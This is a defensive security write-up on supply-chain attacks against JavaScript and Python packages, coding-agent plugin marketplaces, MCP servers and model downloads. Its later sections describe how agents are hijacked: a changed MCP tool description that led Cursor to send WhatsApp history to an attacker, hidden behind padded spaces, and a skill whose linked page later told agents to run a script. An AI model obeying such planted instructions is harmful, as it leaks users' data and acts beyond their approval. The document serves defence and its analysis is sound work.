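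Axios is a JavaScript library for sending web requests. In March 2026, attackers spent about two weeks deceiving its lead maintainer. They posed as the founder of a real company, invited him to a Slack workspace with fake staff profiles, and arranged a video meeting. A message in the meeting told him that something on his computer was out of date, and the software he installed to fix it gave the attackers remote control. This account comes from the maintainer and was shared on a security mailing list by Solar Designer (2026) in *Re*. Google attributed the attack to a North Korean group, according to The Hacker News (2026).

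The attackers used the maintainer's npm login to publish Axios 1.14.1 at 00:21 UTC on 31 March, with an added dependency that installed a backdoor. Users posted warnings on GitHub, but the attackers used his account to delete them. npm removed the release at 03:15.

An automated GitHub Actions job at OpenAI downloaded and ran a compromised version of Axios. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) explains that the job was part of signing the company's Mac apps and had access to the certificate and notarization material for ChatGPT Desktop, Codex, the Codex command-line tool and the browser Atlas. The malware might therefore have copied the certificate's private key.

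OpenAI concluded that this had probably not happened, because of when the malware ran and when the job received the certificate, but it replaced the certificate anyway. It found no evidence that anyone had accessed user data, broken into its systems or altered its software. It also checked every notarization made with the old certificate and found no unexpected ones.

OpenAI blamed two errors in the job's configuration. The job identified an action (a reusable step) by a floating tag, a version label that can later point to different code, instead of by a commit hash. It also set no minimum age for new packages, so it accepted a version of Axios that was less than three hours old. Fixing only the tag might not have been enough, because an action pinned to a commit can still download the newest version of a package when it runs.

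### TanStack and OpenAI's code repositories

TanStack is a family of JavaScript libraries for building web applications. On 11 May 2026, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages within about six minutes. TanStack's *Postmortem* (2026) traces the attack through these steps:

1. The attacker proposed a code change from their own copy of the repository. An automated size check ran the proposed code before any maintainer had approved it.
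2. That code put malicious files into a cache of packages, which the project's release job also used.
3. About eight hours later, a maintainer accepted an unrelated change. This started the release job, which loaded the files from the cache and ran them.
4. The malware copied an identity token from the job's memory and used it to publish directly to npm.

The published packages stole credentials from the machines that installed them. They also looked for other packages the victim maintained and republished those with the same malware. It spread to more than 170 packages, including some of the model provider Mistral AI's, according to SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026). (SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, is a project that sets standards for secure builds.)

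The malware reached two OpenAI employees' devices. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) says the attackers used the devices to get into some internal code repositories and copied "limited credential material". These repositories contained signing certificates for OpenAI's iOS, macOS and Windows products, and the report's Q&A adds Android. OpenAI doesn't say whether the attackers copied the signing keys. It found no evidence of misused credentials, access to customer data, or malware signed with its certificates.

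After the Axios incident, OpenAI had begun to set a minimum age for new packages across the company. The two devices did not yet have the new settings, which OpenAI says would have prevented the download.

The TanStack attack led to a ransom incident at Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, according to the company's *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident*. Investigators found no tampering with the code delivered to users.

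### Why OpenAI delayed revocation

OpenAI could have asked Apple to revoke the exposed certificates immediately. Instead it set dates several weeks ahead.

| | Axios | TanStack |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious release | 31 March | 11 May |
| OpenAI's announcement | 10 April | 13 May |
| Date set for revoking the macOS certificate | 8 May | 12 June |
| Days from malicious release to revocation | 38 | 32 |

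The second revocation applied to the certificate that had replaced the first revoked one. The Codex command-line tool used this replacement from version 0.119.0 through version 0.130.0. Mac users therefore had to update twice in about two months.

Revoking a certificate affects genuine apps as well as fake ones. macOS blocks new downloads and first launches of anything signed with it, and OpenAI warned that older versions of its apps might stop working. Delaying revocation gave the apps' built-in updaters time to install versions signed with the new certificate.

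In the meantime, OpenAI worked with Apple to block new notarizations under the old certificate. A thief with OpenAI's old key could still sign a fake ChatGPT app, but could no longer get Apple to notarize it, so macOS would block the app by default. Genuine apps that Apple had already notarized continued to work.

A user could still override the warning, perhaps by following instructions on a fake download page. A script might also install a fake app without the download tag that triggers Gatekeeper's check.

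Windows has no notarization step, so this block can't stop a fake Windows program. OpenAI said Windows users didn't need to do anything and gave no separate revocation date for the Windows certificate. Windows signatures can include a trusted timestamp, which lets a CA revoke a certificate from a chosen date without invalidating programs signed before then. That may be why OpenAI didn't require Windows users to update.

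The delay seems reasonable because OpenAI had found no sign of misuse and promised to revoke earlier if it did. If attackers had already been distributing malware signed as OpenAI, avoiding inconvenience to users with old versions would have been a poor reason to wait.

### LiteLLM

LiteLLM is the name of both a relay and a Python library for sending requests to many model providers. On 24 March 2026, attackers published malicious versions of the library (1.82.7 and 1.82.8) on PyPI, the public registry for Python packages. A developer could get the malware by running the usual installation command.

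The attackers had not changed LiteLLM's source code. They got in through Trivy, a tool that scans software for vulnerabilities, after a criminal group had compromised it. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, identify three weaknesses in LiteLLM's release process:

- It did not pin Trivy to one version, so it ran a malicious one.
- All of its steps shared one environment, so the scanner could reach credentials intended for publishing.
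- Those credentials were long-lived and stored in environment variables.

The malicious releases collected environment variables, SSH keys, cloud credentials, Kubernetes tokens (logins for systems that run containers) and database passwords. They encrypted this data and sent it to models.litellm.cloud, a lookalike domain, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). Many AI clients keep their provider keys in environment variables, so the attackers probably obtained many of them.

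LiteLLM version 1.82.7 ran the malware only when a program loaded its relay component. Willison (2026) pointed out in *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8* that installing version 1.82.8 was enough to run the malware, because that version also contained a file that Python runs automatically.

LiteLLM says the releases were live for about 40 minutes, but PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine. PyPI's figure is more credible because PyPI quarantined the releases itself. LiteLLM also advises anyone who installed the package between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC to check their system, a window that covers the longer period.

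Users downloaded the malicious versions more than 119,000 times, or about 780 times a minute. LiteLLM normally gets about 1,700 installations a minute, so PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of installations fetched whatever version was latest. The estimate is rough because traffic varies during the week. The number of victims is unknown because one machine can download a package many times.

Some victims may never have heard of LiteLLM, because agent frameworks and MCP servers can install it as a dependency. The Hacker News reported that GitGuardian found 1,750 Python packages whose configuration would automatically fetch the malicious versions. Users of LiteLLM's official Docker image were safe because the image pinned its dependencies.

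### Lockfiles with digests

A lockfile extends version pinning to everything a program depends on.

1. The developer's package tool chooses a version of each dependency, including the dependencies of dependencies.
2. It writes the exact versions and their digests into a file, which the developer stores with the source code.
3. Later installations download only those versions and stop if a digest doesn't match.

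The digests are essential. PyPI warns that the common command `pip freeze` records only names and versions, so its output is not a lockfile.

A lockfile protects a project only between updates. If a developer had updated a lockfile while LiteLLM 1.82.8 was the newest version, the update would have recorded the malicious package's digest. Every colleague who then installed from that lockfile would have received the malware, and the digest check would have passed.

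### Release-age delays

With a release-age delay, the package installer ignores each new version until it has been public for a set time. This blocks a malicious release if someone finds it and the registry removes it before the delay ends. PyPI gives three days as an example. Telnyx, another Python package the same attackers compromised, was exposed for 3 hours and 42 minutes, so a three-day delay would have blocked the malicious release.

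An outside researcher reported the TanStack packages within about half an hour. Removing them took longer because npm doesn't let maintainers withdraw a package that other packages depend on, so TanStack had to ask npm's security team to do it.

The delay only helps if somebody finds the malware before it ends. TanStack says it was lucky that the attacker's code broke the project's tests, which made the attack easier to notice. Malware that does nothing for its first week could get past a three-day delay. Detection might also slow down if everyone waited, because users help to report malware. PyPI received 13 reports about LiteLLM from concerned users. Security researchers would still find some attacks, since they scan new packages without depending on them.

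To avoid holding back security fixes, Dependabot and Renovate, two tools that update dependencies automatically, skip the delay for security updates by default.

### Isolated signing and hardware-held keys

A publisher can build its software in one place and sign it in another. The signing key stays in a hardware security module, a device that makes signatures but never releases the key.

1. The build job creates the finished file without access to the signing key.
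2. A separate signing job, which runs no outside packages, receives the file and sends its digest to the device.
3. The device signs the digest, ideally after a person has approved the request, and records it.

If OpenAI had kept all its signing keys this way, malware in a build job or on an employee's laptop could not have copied them. An attacker might still have stolen a login for requesting signatures, but OpenAI could then have cancelled it and checked the device's records. If the records showed no unexpected signatures, OpenAI might not have needed to revoke the certificate.

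Like The Update Framework's signature thresholds, a hardware device doesn't detect malicious code in a file that the publisher signs unknowingly.

Isolation would also have helped LiteLLM, where the attackers wanted publishing credentials instead of a signing key. Dholakia and Jaff now plan to run unit tests, integration tests, security scans and publishing in four separate environments.

### Trusted publishing

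With trusted publishing, a project no longer needs a stored password to upload packages. The maintainer tells the registry which repository and workflow may publish. That workflow then exchanges its identity token for a short-lived upload token, as with workload identity at a model provider.

Trusted publishing would have left no long-lived PyPI credential for the malicious scanner to steal from LiteLLM, which has since adopted it. But a project also has to disable its old credentials. Axios already used trusted publishing for its genuine 1.x releases, yet the npm registry still accepted a stolen token, which the attackers used to publish 1.14.1 by hand, according to Trend Micro.

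Trusted publishing doesn't prevent misuse from inside the approved workflow. The malware that compromised TanStack used the project's own identity token, and no person had to review the release. PyPI recommends requiring a review before publication.

### Build provenance

Build provenance is a signed record of how a package was made, including its source repository, workflow and build platform. An installer can check this record against the expected values and reject a package that doesn't match. If users' installers had required a record from Axios's usual workflow, they would have rejected the version the attackers uploaded by hand.

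The same check would have accepted the malicious TanStack packages. Their records correctly named TanStack's repository and release workflow, because the malware ran in that workflow. Several reports said the packages had valid SLSA Level 3 records, but according to SLSA, npm's system meets only Level 2.

At Level 2, a hosted build platform produces and authenticates the record. At Level 3, the platform must also prevent builds from influencing one another and keep the signing credentials out of their reach. The SLSA project says these rules would have stopped the TanStack attack. The project is judging its own standard, but the claim is plausible because the attacker needed both the shared cache and the token. Level 3 does not establish that the source code is harmless.

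Publishers can also watch for mismatches between the outcome of a release job and what appears on the registry. Both TanStack release jobs failed, but packages appeared on npm while they were running. An alert for that combination could have revealed the attack within minutes.

An independent party can also rebuild the package from the same source. If the build is reproducible, meaning the same source always produces the same bytes, a different digest shows that something changed during one of the builds.

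### Public signature logs

Sigstore, a free signing service for open-source software, combines short-lived keys with a public log.

1. The publisher's workflow creates a temporary key pair and proves its identity with a token.
2. Sigstore's CA issues a certificate for that key, valid for only a few minutes.
3. The workflow signs the file, records the signature in a public log and discards the private key.
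4. The user's software checks the signature, the publisher's identity and the log entry.

An attacker has no long-term signing key to steal, but one who controls the workflow can still sign files, as happened at TanStack. The publisher can detect such signatures by monitoring the log. TanStack had no internal alerts for its own releases and learned of the attack from outsiders.

LiteLLM has signed its Docker images with Sigstore's Cosign tool since version 1.83.0-nightly. It uses one fixed key instead of temporary ones, so it has to keep that key secret. LiteLLM recommends fetching the matching public key from a particular commit, because a commit hash can't later refer to a different key.

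### Which safeguards would have stopped these attacks

A release-age delay is the easiest of these safeguards for users to adopt, and a three-day delay would probably have blocked all three attacks. The table compares it with the others. For LiteLLM, the first two rows refer to its users, and the next two refer to the company's release process.

| Safeguard | Axios at OpenAI | TanStack at OpenAI | LiteLLM |
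|---|---|---|---|
| Lockfile with digests | Yes, if created before the attack and applied to everything the job installed | Yes, unless the employees were adding or updating a TanStack package | Yes, unless users were adding or updating LiteLLM |
| Three-day release-age delay | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Isolated signing or publishing | Would have protected the key, but not kept the malware out | The same | Yes, if the scanner couldn't reach the publishing credentials |
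| Trusted publishing | Only if Axios had disabled its old token | No, the attacker used it | Probably, if the scanner couldn't request a publishing token |
| Installer that checks provenance | Yes | No | Only if LiteLLM had already been publishing provenance |
| SLSA Level 3 build platform | No, the attackers bypassed the build | Yes, according to SLSA | No, the attackers bypassed the build |
| Public signature log | Could have shown that the usual signature was missing | Could have alerted TanStack, but not blocked the packages | Only if LiteLLM had already been signing its packages |

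## Updates to plugins, skills and remote tools

A package installer with a lockfile compares every download with a digest it already has. Similarly, a plugin marketplace for coding agents can pin each plugin to one reviewed commit. In September 2026, the security firm AIR reported that four widely used agents requested the pinned commit but never checked that they had received it.

### How an agent installs a plugin

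A plugin marketplace is usually just a catalogue file. The plugins themselves are often in Git repositories that belong to their authors, so the marketplace's operator controls the list but not the code. Installation works roughly like this:

1. The user picks a plugin from the listing. In Claude Code, the command `/plugin` opens a panel for this, and the installer then asks for a scope, according to Anthropic.
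2. The agent reads the plugin's entry in the catalogue. This gives the repository's address and, if the marketplace pins its plugins, a 40-character commit identifier.
3. The agent clones the repository, which means it downloads the files along with their history.
4. It runs a checkout, which tells Git to put the files from the pinned commit into the plugin's folder.
5. It loads the plugin, including any scripts.
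6. Later, it reads the catalogue again in the background. If the marketplace has approved a newer commit and changed the pin, the agent repeats the checkout. Claude Code and Codex do this by default.

If an entry has no pin, the user installs whatever is on the repository's default branch at that moment. As Red Hat (2026) points out, one malicious commit left on that branch reaches everyone who installs the plugin afterwards.

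### How Plugin4Shell got around the pin

Git lets the owner of a repository give a branch almost any name, even one that looks exactly like a commit identifier. If a name fits both a branch and a commit, `git checkout` chooses the branch, as Constantin explains. AIR's attack, Plugin4Shell, relies on this:

1. The attacker controls a plugin's repository and publishes a harmless update. The marketplace reviews it and pins the new commit.
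2. The attacker creates a branch named after that commit, puts different code on it and makes it the repository's default branch.
3. An agent clones the repository. Git creates a local branch only for the default branch, which is why the attacker had to change the default.
4. The agent requests the pinned identifier, and Git checks out the branch of that name. The command succeeds, so the agent reports that it has installed the pinned commit.

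The missing check fits on one line:

`test "$(git rev-parse HEAD)" = "$PIN"`

`HEAD` is the commit Git has checked out. If it differs from the pin, the agent must stop before loading anything from the folder.

Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the command line, had a different version of the flaw. It fetched the pinned commit and then checked out `FETCH_HEAD`, Git's label for the last commit it fetched. If the repository's default branch was also named `FETCH_HEAD`, Git checked out that branch instead of the pinned commit.

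AIR calls the flaw "zero-click" because the background update repeats the checkout without asking the user. The user must already have the plugin and the marketplace must change the pin, but an attacker can get the pin changed by submitting a harmless update.

The version of the attack that affects Claude Code, Codex and Copilot works only if the repository's host allows branch names that look like commit identifiers. GitHub rejects such names, but Bitbucket and self-hosted Git servers allow them, according to Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched*. GitHub's rule probably protected most public plugins. The rule doesn't cover the name `FETCH_HEAD`, though GitHub may block that name with another rule.

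### Which agents have a fix

| Agent | First fixed version | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 2.1.179, released on 16 June 2026 | Anthropic confirmed the fix to AIR on 17 June |
| Codex | 0.146.0 | OpenAI listed the change in its release notes, and AIR verified it on 12 August |
| GitHub Copilot | None known as of November 2026 | GitHub pointed to its ban on such branch names |
| Gemini CLI | None planned | Google confirmed on 4 August that it would not patch the product |

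AIR found the flaw in May and told all four vendors in June. Digital Matters (2026) checked the vendors' pages on 27 September and found no Copilot release that verifies the commit after checkout. GitHub doesn't appear to have announced one since.

GitHub responded to the report by saying that its platform blocks branches and tags that imitate commit identifiers. The researchers replied that Copilot also accepts repositories hosted elsewhere, according to ilSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI*. The researchers have the better argument, since a host can protect only the repositories it hosts, while the agent handles every plugin it installs. Codex also allows other hosts, and has accepted marketplaces from any Git address since April 2026, according to GitClear's *Codex* (2026).

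In November, GitHub gave administrators a setting that requires Copilot's skills, MCP servers and other additions to come through plugins, as KBY Technologies' *GitHub Copilot Plugin-Only Setting and Agent 365 Audit Streaming* reports. The setting helps a company control where its additions come from, but it also makes the missing check more important for any company whose plugins are not on GitHub.

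Google is retiring Gemini CLI for most users and recommends its newer agent, Antigravity. Antigravity has no plugin pinning for this attack to bypass, but an agent without pinning needs another way to keep a plugin from changing after review.

As of 18 September, Plugin4Shell had no CVE number and none of the four vendors had published an advisory, so a scanner that looks for known CVEs would not flag an old version. The release notes for Claude Code 2.1.179 list nine changes, none about plugin pins. Sakis.Tech (2026), citing The Register, reported on 21 September that nobody knew of a real attack.

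### Taking over an abandoned repository

Plugin4Shell requires control of a plugin's repository. An attacker can write a plugin of their own, steal a maintainer's login, or take over a repository whose owner has moved on. CraftedSignal (2026) describes how the last of these works on GitHub:

1. A plugin's author renames their GitHub account, which frees the old name.
2. The attacker registers the old name and creates a repository with the same name as the original.
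3. The marketplace still lists the old address, so new users download the attacker's code.

GitHub prevents people from reusing the names of some popular repositories, but smaller ones may remain exposed. CraftedSignal counted seven vulnerable repositories, which together supplied 121 skills.

AIR reports much larger numbers, with 925 skills affected by takeovers and 134,000 agents using them. Help Net Security writes that the skills "had been hijacked" from their maintainers, which would mean hundreds of real attacks. But Sakis.Tech understands AIR to have taken over the repositories itself, which would make this a large demonstration. Help Net Security doesn't explain how AIR counted the skills or the agents, so both figures are best treated as the security vendor's own estimates.

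An attacker who takes over a GitHub address can't use the branch trick against Claude Code, Codex or Copilot, because GitHub rejects the branch name. The full chain that AIR claims to have proven, from taking over a repository to defeating the pin, therefore needs a repository on another host, or a user who installs the plugin without a pin.

A pin that the agent verifies protects against a takeover. The installation fails if the attacker's new repository lacks the pinned commit, and if the attacker has copied the original history, the agent installs the reviewed code. This protection lasts until the marketplace accepts a new commit from the attacker, so automatic pin updates remove most of the benefit.

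### AIR's test skill

AIR's other widely quoted figure comes from an experiment it published in June 2026. The firm wrote a skill called brand-landingpage and presented it as a way to build a web page with Stitch, Google's design tool. It submitted the skill to a marketplace repository with about 36,000 stars (GitHub's equivalent of likes), and the maintainers accepted it after a few days. AIR then advertised it on Instagram.

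*Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) examines the skill's instructions, which told the agent to treat the Stitch documentation as authoritative, install the necessary software, and avoid troubling the user with technicalities. These instructions would be reasonable for a new tool, and the skill contained no malicious code. But its documentation link led to stitch-design.ai, a domain that belonged to AIR instead of Google.

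At first the link led to Google's genuine documentation, and every scanner AIR tried rated the skill safe. Once enough people had installed it, AIR changed the page to instruct agents to download and run a script. The script emailed the user's address to AIR and did nothing else.

AIR used these messages to count about 26,000 agents. The Hacker News notes that nobody has confirmed the number and that AIR was launching its own marketplace at the time. It is also unclear what AIR counted as one agent. If it counted messages, a person who ran the skill three times may appear three times. If it counted addresses, someone with three computers would appear only once.

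A verified pin would not have stopped this attack, because the skill's files never changed. One remedy is to copy the setup instructions into the skill, where the pin would cover them. A marketplace could require this, or at least check who owns every domain from which a skill tells the agent to take instructions.

Hoppe found the file still in the marketplace's repository in September, three months after AIR published the trick, although Help Net Security says the plugin spread "before being pulled".

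### What marketplace review misses

A review covers only the version reviewed, not later updates. Criminals exploited this on skills.sh, a public registry run by Vercel. They copied existing skills under similar names, waited for people to install them, and later added instructions to steal SSH keys, cloud credentials and other secrets. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that the security firm Zenity counted more than 1.7 million installations (not users) for one family of these skills.

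Vercel and GitHub removed the malicious skills within 12 hours of Zenity's report, according to The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale*. Removing a listing doesn't delete installed copies, so each victim has to delete them manually. An agent could check installed plugins against a signed list of withdrawn ones and disable any that match.

Some marketplaces hardly review anything. In *AgentBaiting* (2026), the security firm Island reports more than 800 malicious GitHub repositories posing as skills or MCP servers. They appeared over 600 times in public registries and catalogues.

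Automatic scanners also have limits. Three weeks before AIR's experiment, the security firm Trail of Bits got malicious skills past several of them, including Cisco's. The Hacker News explains that a scanner examines a fixed package, so an attacker can keep changing the package until it passes.

A careful review is most useful when the pin changes. The reviewer can then compare the new commit with the last approved one, which is usually far less work than rereading the whole plugin. Reviewers should also recheck linked pages between releases, since those can change at any time.

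### A pinned commit from someone else's fork

A correct pin guarantees which files the user gets, but not who wrote them. On GitHub, anyone can fork a public repository, or copy it to their own account. GitHub stores the original and its forks together, so it can return a commit from a fork even when the request uses the original repository's address. The security firm Chainguard calls these "imposter commits".

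Suppose modelhost.example publishes a popular plugin on GitHub, and a marketplace pins it.

1. An attacker forks the repository and adds a commit with a backdoor. The author's name in a Git commit is free text, so the attacker can enter the name of a modelhost employee.
2. The attacker sends the marketplace an update that changes only the pin. The repository's address is still modelhost's.
3. A reviewer who opens the commit under that address sees modelhost's name above the code. GitHub displays a warning that the commit belongs to no branch of this repository, but the reviewer may miss it.
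4. If the reviewer approves the update, the check that would have stopped Plugin4Shell succeeds, because the agent receives exactly the commit in the pin.

Whether the last step works depends on how the agent downloads the plugin. An ordinary clone contains only the repository's own branches and tags, so the checkout should fail. An agent that fetches a commit directly by its identifier, as Gemini CLI did, would probably receive the attacker's code.

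Marketplaces can prevent this by accepting a commit only if it is part of the history of an official branch or release tag. Git can test this with one command:

`git merge-base --is-ancestor "$PIN" origin/main`

An attacker who has taken over the repository can still add a commit to its main branch. To detect that, the marketplace would have to require commits to be signed with a key it has already verified as the author's. Few plugins are likely to have signed commits, since many authors are individuals who have never signed one.

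### Tools that run on another company's server

A plugin can also connect the agent to a remote MCP server. Red Hat describes a chain in which a skill starts a command, the command runs a script, and the script contacts a server, although the user agreed only to install the plugin. The pin fixes the server's address but not the program that runs there.

When an agent connects, the MCP server sends a definition of each tool, with its name, a description and the arguments it accepts. The client passes these definitions to the model, which uses them to decide when and how to call each tool. The protocol allows a server to change its tools during a session and includes a message for announcing changes. Vendors need this to add features, but it also lets them replace a tool that the user has already approved.

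In April 2025 the security firm Invariant Labs demonstrated such a replacement. It connected Cursor to two MCP servers, one that could read and send the user's WhatsApp messages and a malicious one that offered a random fact of the day. The attack went as follows:

1. On the first connection, the malicious server described its tool truthfully, and the user approved it.
2. On a later connection, it sent a new description. This told the model to change how it used the WhatsApp tool, by sending messages to the attacker's number with the user's chat history attached.
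3. The user asked the agent to send an ordinary message. The agent followed the new description and sent the history to the attacker through WhatsApp.

The agent did not have to call the malicious tool, because the model reads the descriptions of all connected tools. Cursor asked for approval before sending the message, but the attackers had put a long run of spaces before the stolen text, so it was outside the visible part of the window.

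Invariant's malicious server ran locally, so an expert could have inspected its code. The operator of a remote server could make the same change without leaving any trace on the user's machine.

### Hashed definitions and renewed approval

A client can detect a changed description by storing a digest when the user approves the tool. If *d* is the tool's definition, the client later accepts it only if

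H(κ(*d*<sub>now</sub>)) = H(κ(*d*<sub>approved</sub>))

where H computes the digest and κ puts the definition into a standard form, as in sign-c. If the digests differ, the client should disable the tool, show the user the old and new text, and ask for approval again. Invariant's scanner, MCP-Scan, included a version of this check. It would have detected the second description in the WhatsApp attack before the model read it, provided it ran on every connection.

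Cursor adopted a similar rule in version 1.3, released in July 2025, after Check Point found a flaw in how it approved local MCP servers. Cursor has since asked for approval again whenever a server's configuration changes. Earlier versions remembered an approval by the server's name. An attacker with access to a shared project could therefore add a harmless server, wait for a colleague to approve it, and then change the command it ran, although Check Point only demonstrated this attack.

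This rule covers the settings on the user's machine. A remote server can change its tools without changing those settings, so a client also needs to check the tool definitions.

Vendors often reword a tool's description to help the model choose the right tool, so users may come to accept prompts about these changes as readily as they accept prompts to trust a folder. A company can reduce the work of reviewing changes by having one person check each one for everyone.

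Another proposal from 2025, ETDI (Enhanced Tool Definition Interface), would have vendors sign their tool definitions and give each one a version number. The client would verify the signature and ask for approval again when the definition changed. The signature would stop an outsider from imitating a well-known vendor's tool or altering its description on the way to the client. Signing alone would not have prevented the WhatsApp attack, since the malicious server's operator could have signed both descriptions.

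Digests and signatures of this kind don't cover what a tool does when the agent calls it. In September 2025, version 1.0.16 of postmark-mcp, an npm package that let agents send email, began sending a hidden copy of every message to an outside address. Earlier versions had behaved normally. The change was in the code that sent the email, which a digest of the tool's description doesn't cover.

Users of postmark-mcp could have protected themselves by pinning an earlier version, because the server ran on their own machines. With a remote email server, they would have had nothing to pin. Someone who needs that control can run an open-source MCP server themselves, from a commit they have checked. Otherwise, the best protection is to restrict the server's access. For example, a calendar server that only needs to find free times should get a token that can read the calendar but not change it, and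 no access to email.

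## Downloading model files

An AI client that runs a model on the user's machine has to download the model first, usually from a public hub such as Hugging Face or Ollama's registry. An attacker who replaces one of the files may be able to run code when the client loads it, or change how the model behaves.

### From a name to loaded weights

Hugging Face keeps each model in a Git repository, under a name made of the author and the model, such as modelhost/summary-7b. A download with its Python library works roughly like this:

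1. The client asks for a name and a revision. Hugging Face's *Hub Python Library documentation* says the revision can be a branch name, a tag or a commit identifier.
2. For each file, the server returns the commit identifier, the size, the download location and an ETag, which for large files is the SHA-256 digest.
3. The client downloads the files. Large ones come from a content delivery network (CDN), a separate set of servers that hold copies.
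4. The client saves each file in a cache under its digest. It also creates a folder for the commit, with links to the files that belong to it, and records which commit the branch pointed to.
5. A loader, such as Hugging Face's Transformers library, reads `config.json`, which describes the model's structure. It builds the model and fills in the weights, the stored numbers that determine what the model does.

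Ollama identifies a model by a name and a tag, such as `summary:7b`, and assumes the tag `latest` if the user gives none. The registry returns a manifest, a short file that lists the size and SHA-256 digest of the weights, prompt template, settings and licence. Ollama downloads the files it doesn't already have, checks each against its digest in the manifest, and then loads the weights. This check is separate from the one that was missing in the Windows app's updater.

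### What a digest from the same server proves

Ollama's digest check catches a file damaged by a network fault, but not one substituted by someone who controls the registry, because that person can change the manifest too. An on-path attacker could also replace both the file and the manifest if the client skips the certificate check, as Amazon's SageMaker SDK did.

When Hugging Face's main server supplies the digest and the CDN supplies the weights, a client that checks the weights against the digest would detect tampering at the CDN but not at the main server.

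HfHub, a download client for the Elixir programming language, has two options for checking a file's SHA-256 digest. `verify_checksum`, which is off by default, checks the digest after download. `expected_sha256` lets the caller supply a digest, such as one from an earlier download or from a colleague who has reviewed the file. Only a digest from a source like these protects against a compromised hub.

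### Fixing a revision

A program that requests the branch `main` gets whatever the publisher uploaded last, and the publisher can also move a tag to another commit. A commit identifier always refers to the same files. These include the weights, because the commit contains the SHA-256 digest of each large file.

In Transformers, the user fixes the revision with one argument:

`from_pretrained("modelhost/summary-7b", revision="<40-character commit identifier>")`

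Hugging Face requires the full commit identifier, not the seven-character version that Git often displays. Short identifiers are also easier to imitate. For example, `ollama list` shows only the first 12 characters (48 bits) of the manifest's digest. An attacker would need about 2⁴⁸ (280 trillion) attempts to make a malicious manifest with the same 12 characters. A high-end graphics card can make ten billion attempts per second, so this would take about eight hours.

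A fixed revision protects against someone who steals the publisher's login and uploads a new version, but less well against someone who controls the hub. Hugging Face's Python client downloads each file separately and doesn't have all the Git data needed to recompute the commit identifier, so it relies on the hub to return the right files. A full Git clone recomputes the digests, and Git's large-file extension checks the weights against the digest in the commit.

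Fixing a revision also means missing corrections, such as a repaired prompt template, until someone reviews the new version and changes the identifier.

### Re-registered model names

A model's name can also pass to a new owner. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), security researchers at Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42, showed in *Model Namespace Reuse* that anyone could register the name of a deleted Hugging Face account and upload a model under the old path. The method resembles the takeover of abandoned plugin repositories on GitHub.

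Whether users get any warning depends on whether the author deleted the original model or transferred it. If the author deleted the account and its models, downloads fail until the attacker recreates the name, which gives users some warning. If the author transferred the model to another account before deleting the old one, Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name to the new one, and downloads keep working. When an attacker registers the old name, the redirect ends and the same request returns the attacker's model.

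Saraf and Balassiano found reusable names in several places:

- On Google's Vertex AI, they registered an abandoned author name and uploaded a model with a hidden program that connected back to their server. When they deployed the model through Google's catalogue, they gained access to the container it ran in.
- On Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, the same method gave them the permissions of the machine that served the model.
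- Kaggle, a Google-owned site for data scientists, also offered several vulnerable models from Hugging Face.
- Thousands of open-source projects on GitHub referred to names that an attacker could claim, sometimes in default settings or example code.

These were demonstrations. The researchers removed their backdoors afterwards and reported the problem to Google in February 2025. Google now scans its catalogue every day for models whose author no longer exists and blocks their deployment. Saraf and Balassiano describe no comparable change at Microsoft or Hugging Face, and they wrote in September 2025 that the risk remained. A daily scan could also miss a name that an attacker claims between scans.

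As with plugins, a fixed revision protects users against this kind of takeover. For important systems, Saraf and Balassiano recommend checking the model and then copying it to the company's own storage, which also protects against deletion.

### Model files that contain code

Many older models use pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object. Loading the file runs those instructions, which can call almost any Python function. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) gives an example in which a few bytes at the start of a model file delete the developer's files as soon as the model loads. PyTorch's usual save function, `torch.save`, produces pickle-based files, and the tools joblib and dill have the same weakness.

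Safer formats have existed for years, but *PickleBall* (2025) found that pickle models were still common among Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month, and that their monthly downloads were rising. This trend probably overstates how often people load pickle files, because many repositories also include a safer copy, which Transformers normally loads instead. A user or program can still choose the pickle file.

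Some models also come with their own Python code, usually because their architecture is new and Transformers doesn't support it yet. Transformers runs this code only if the user sets `trust_remote_code=True`. *The Custody Envelope Threshold* (2026) reports that the Transformers documentation advises users to verify the code and pin a revision. If the code is in a different repository from the weights, pinning the model's revision doesn't pin the code. Transformers has a separate setting for that, `code_revision`, which follows the main branch by default. Microsoft is stricter about Hugging Face models that customers import into Azure. It restricts custom code, requires the Safetensors format and scans the files first.

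Attackers can succeed without a flaw in the loader. In spring 2026, a repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter topped Hugging Face's list of trending models, with about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours. It contained a program that stole browser data, SSH keys and cryptocurrency wallets, but users had to start it themselves. Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection* describes this attack. Nobody knows how many people who downloaded the files ran the program.

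### CVE-2026-4372 in Transformers

Pluto Security also found a flaw that ran a stranger's code even with `trust_remote_code` off. It was in the handling of `config.json`, a text file that most people would consider harmless:

1. A user loads a model with the normal `from_pretrained()` call.
2. Transformers copies every field from `config.json` into its own settings, including fields meant only for internal use.
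3. The internal field `_attn_implementation_internal` selects the code for attention, the part of a model that relates words to one another. If the value looks like a repository name, Transformers treats it as a repository of optimised code.
4. Transformers downloads the Python code from that repository and runs it with the user's permissions, without a warning.

Pinning a revision would not reliably have prevented this. It fixes the contents of `config.json`, but the field can name a second repository without specifying a version, so an attacker could change the code there after a review.

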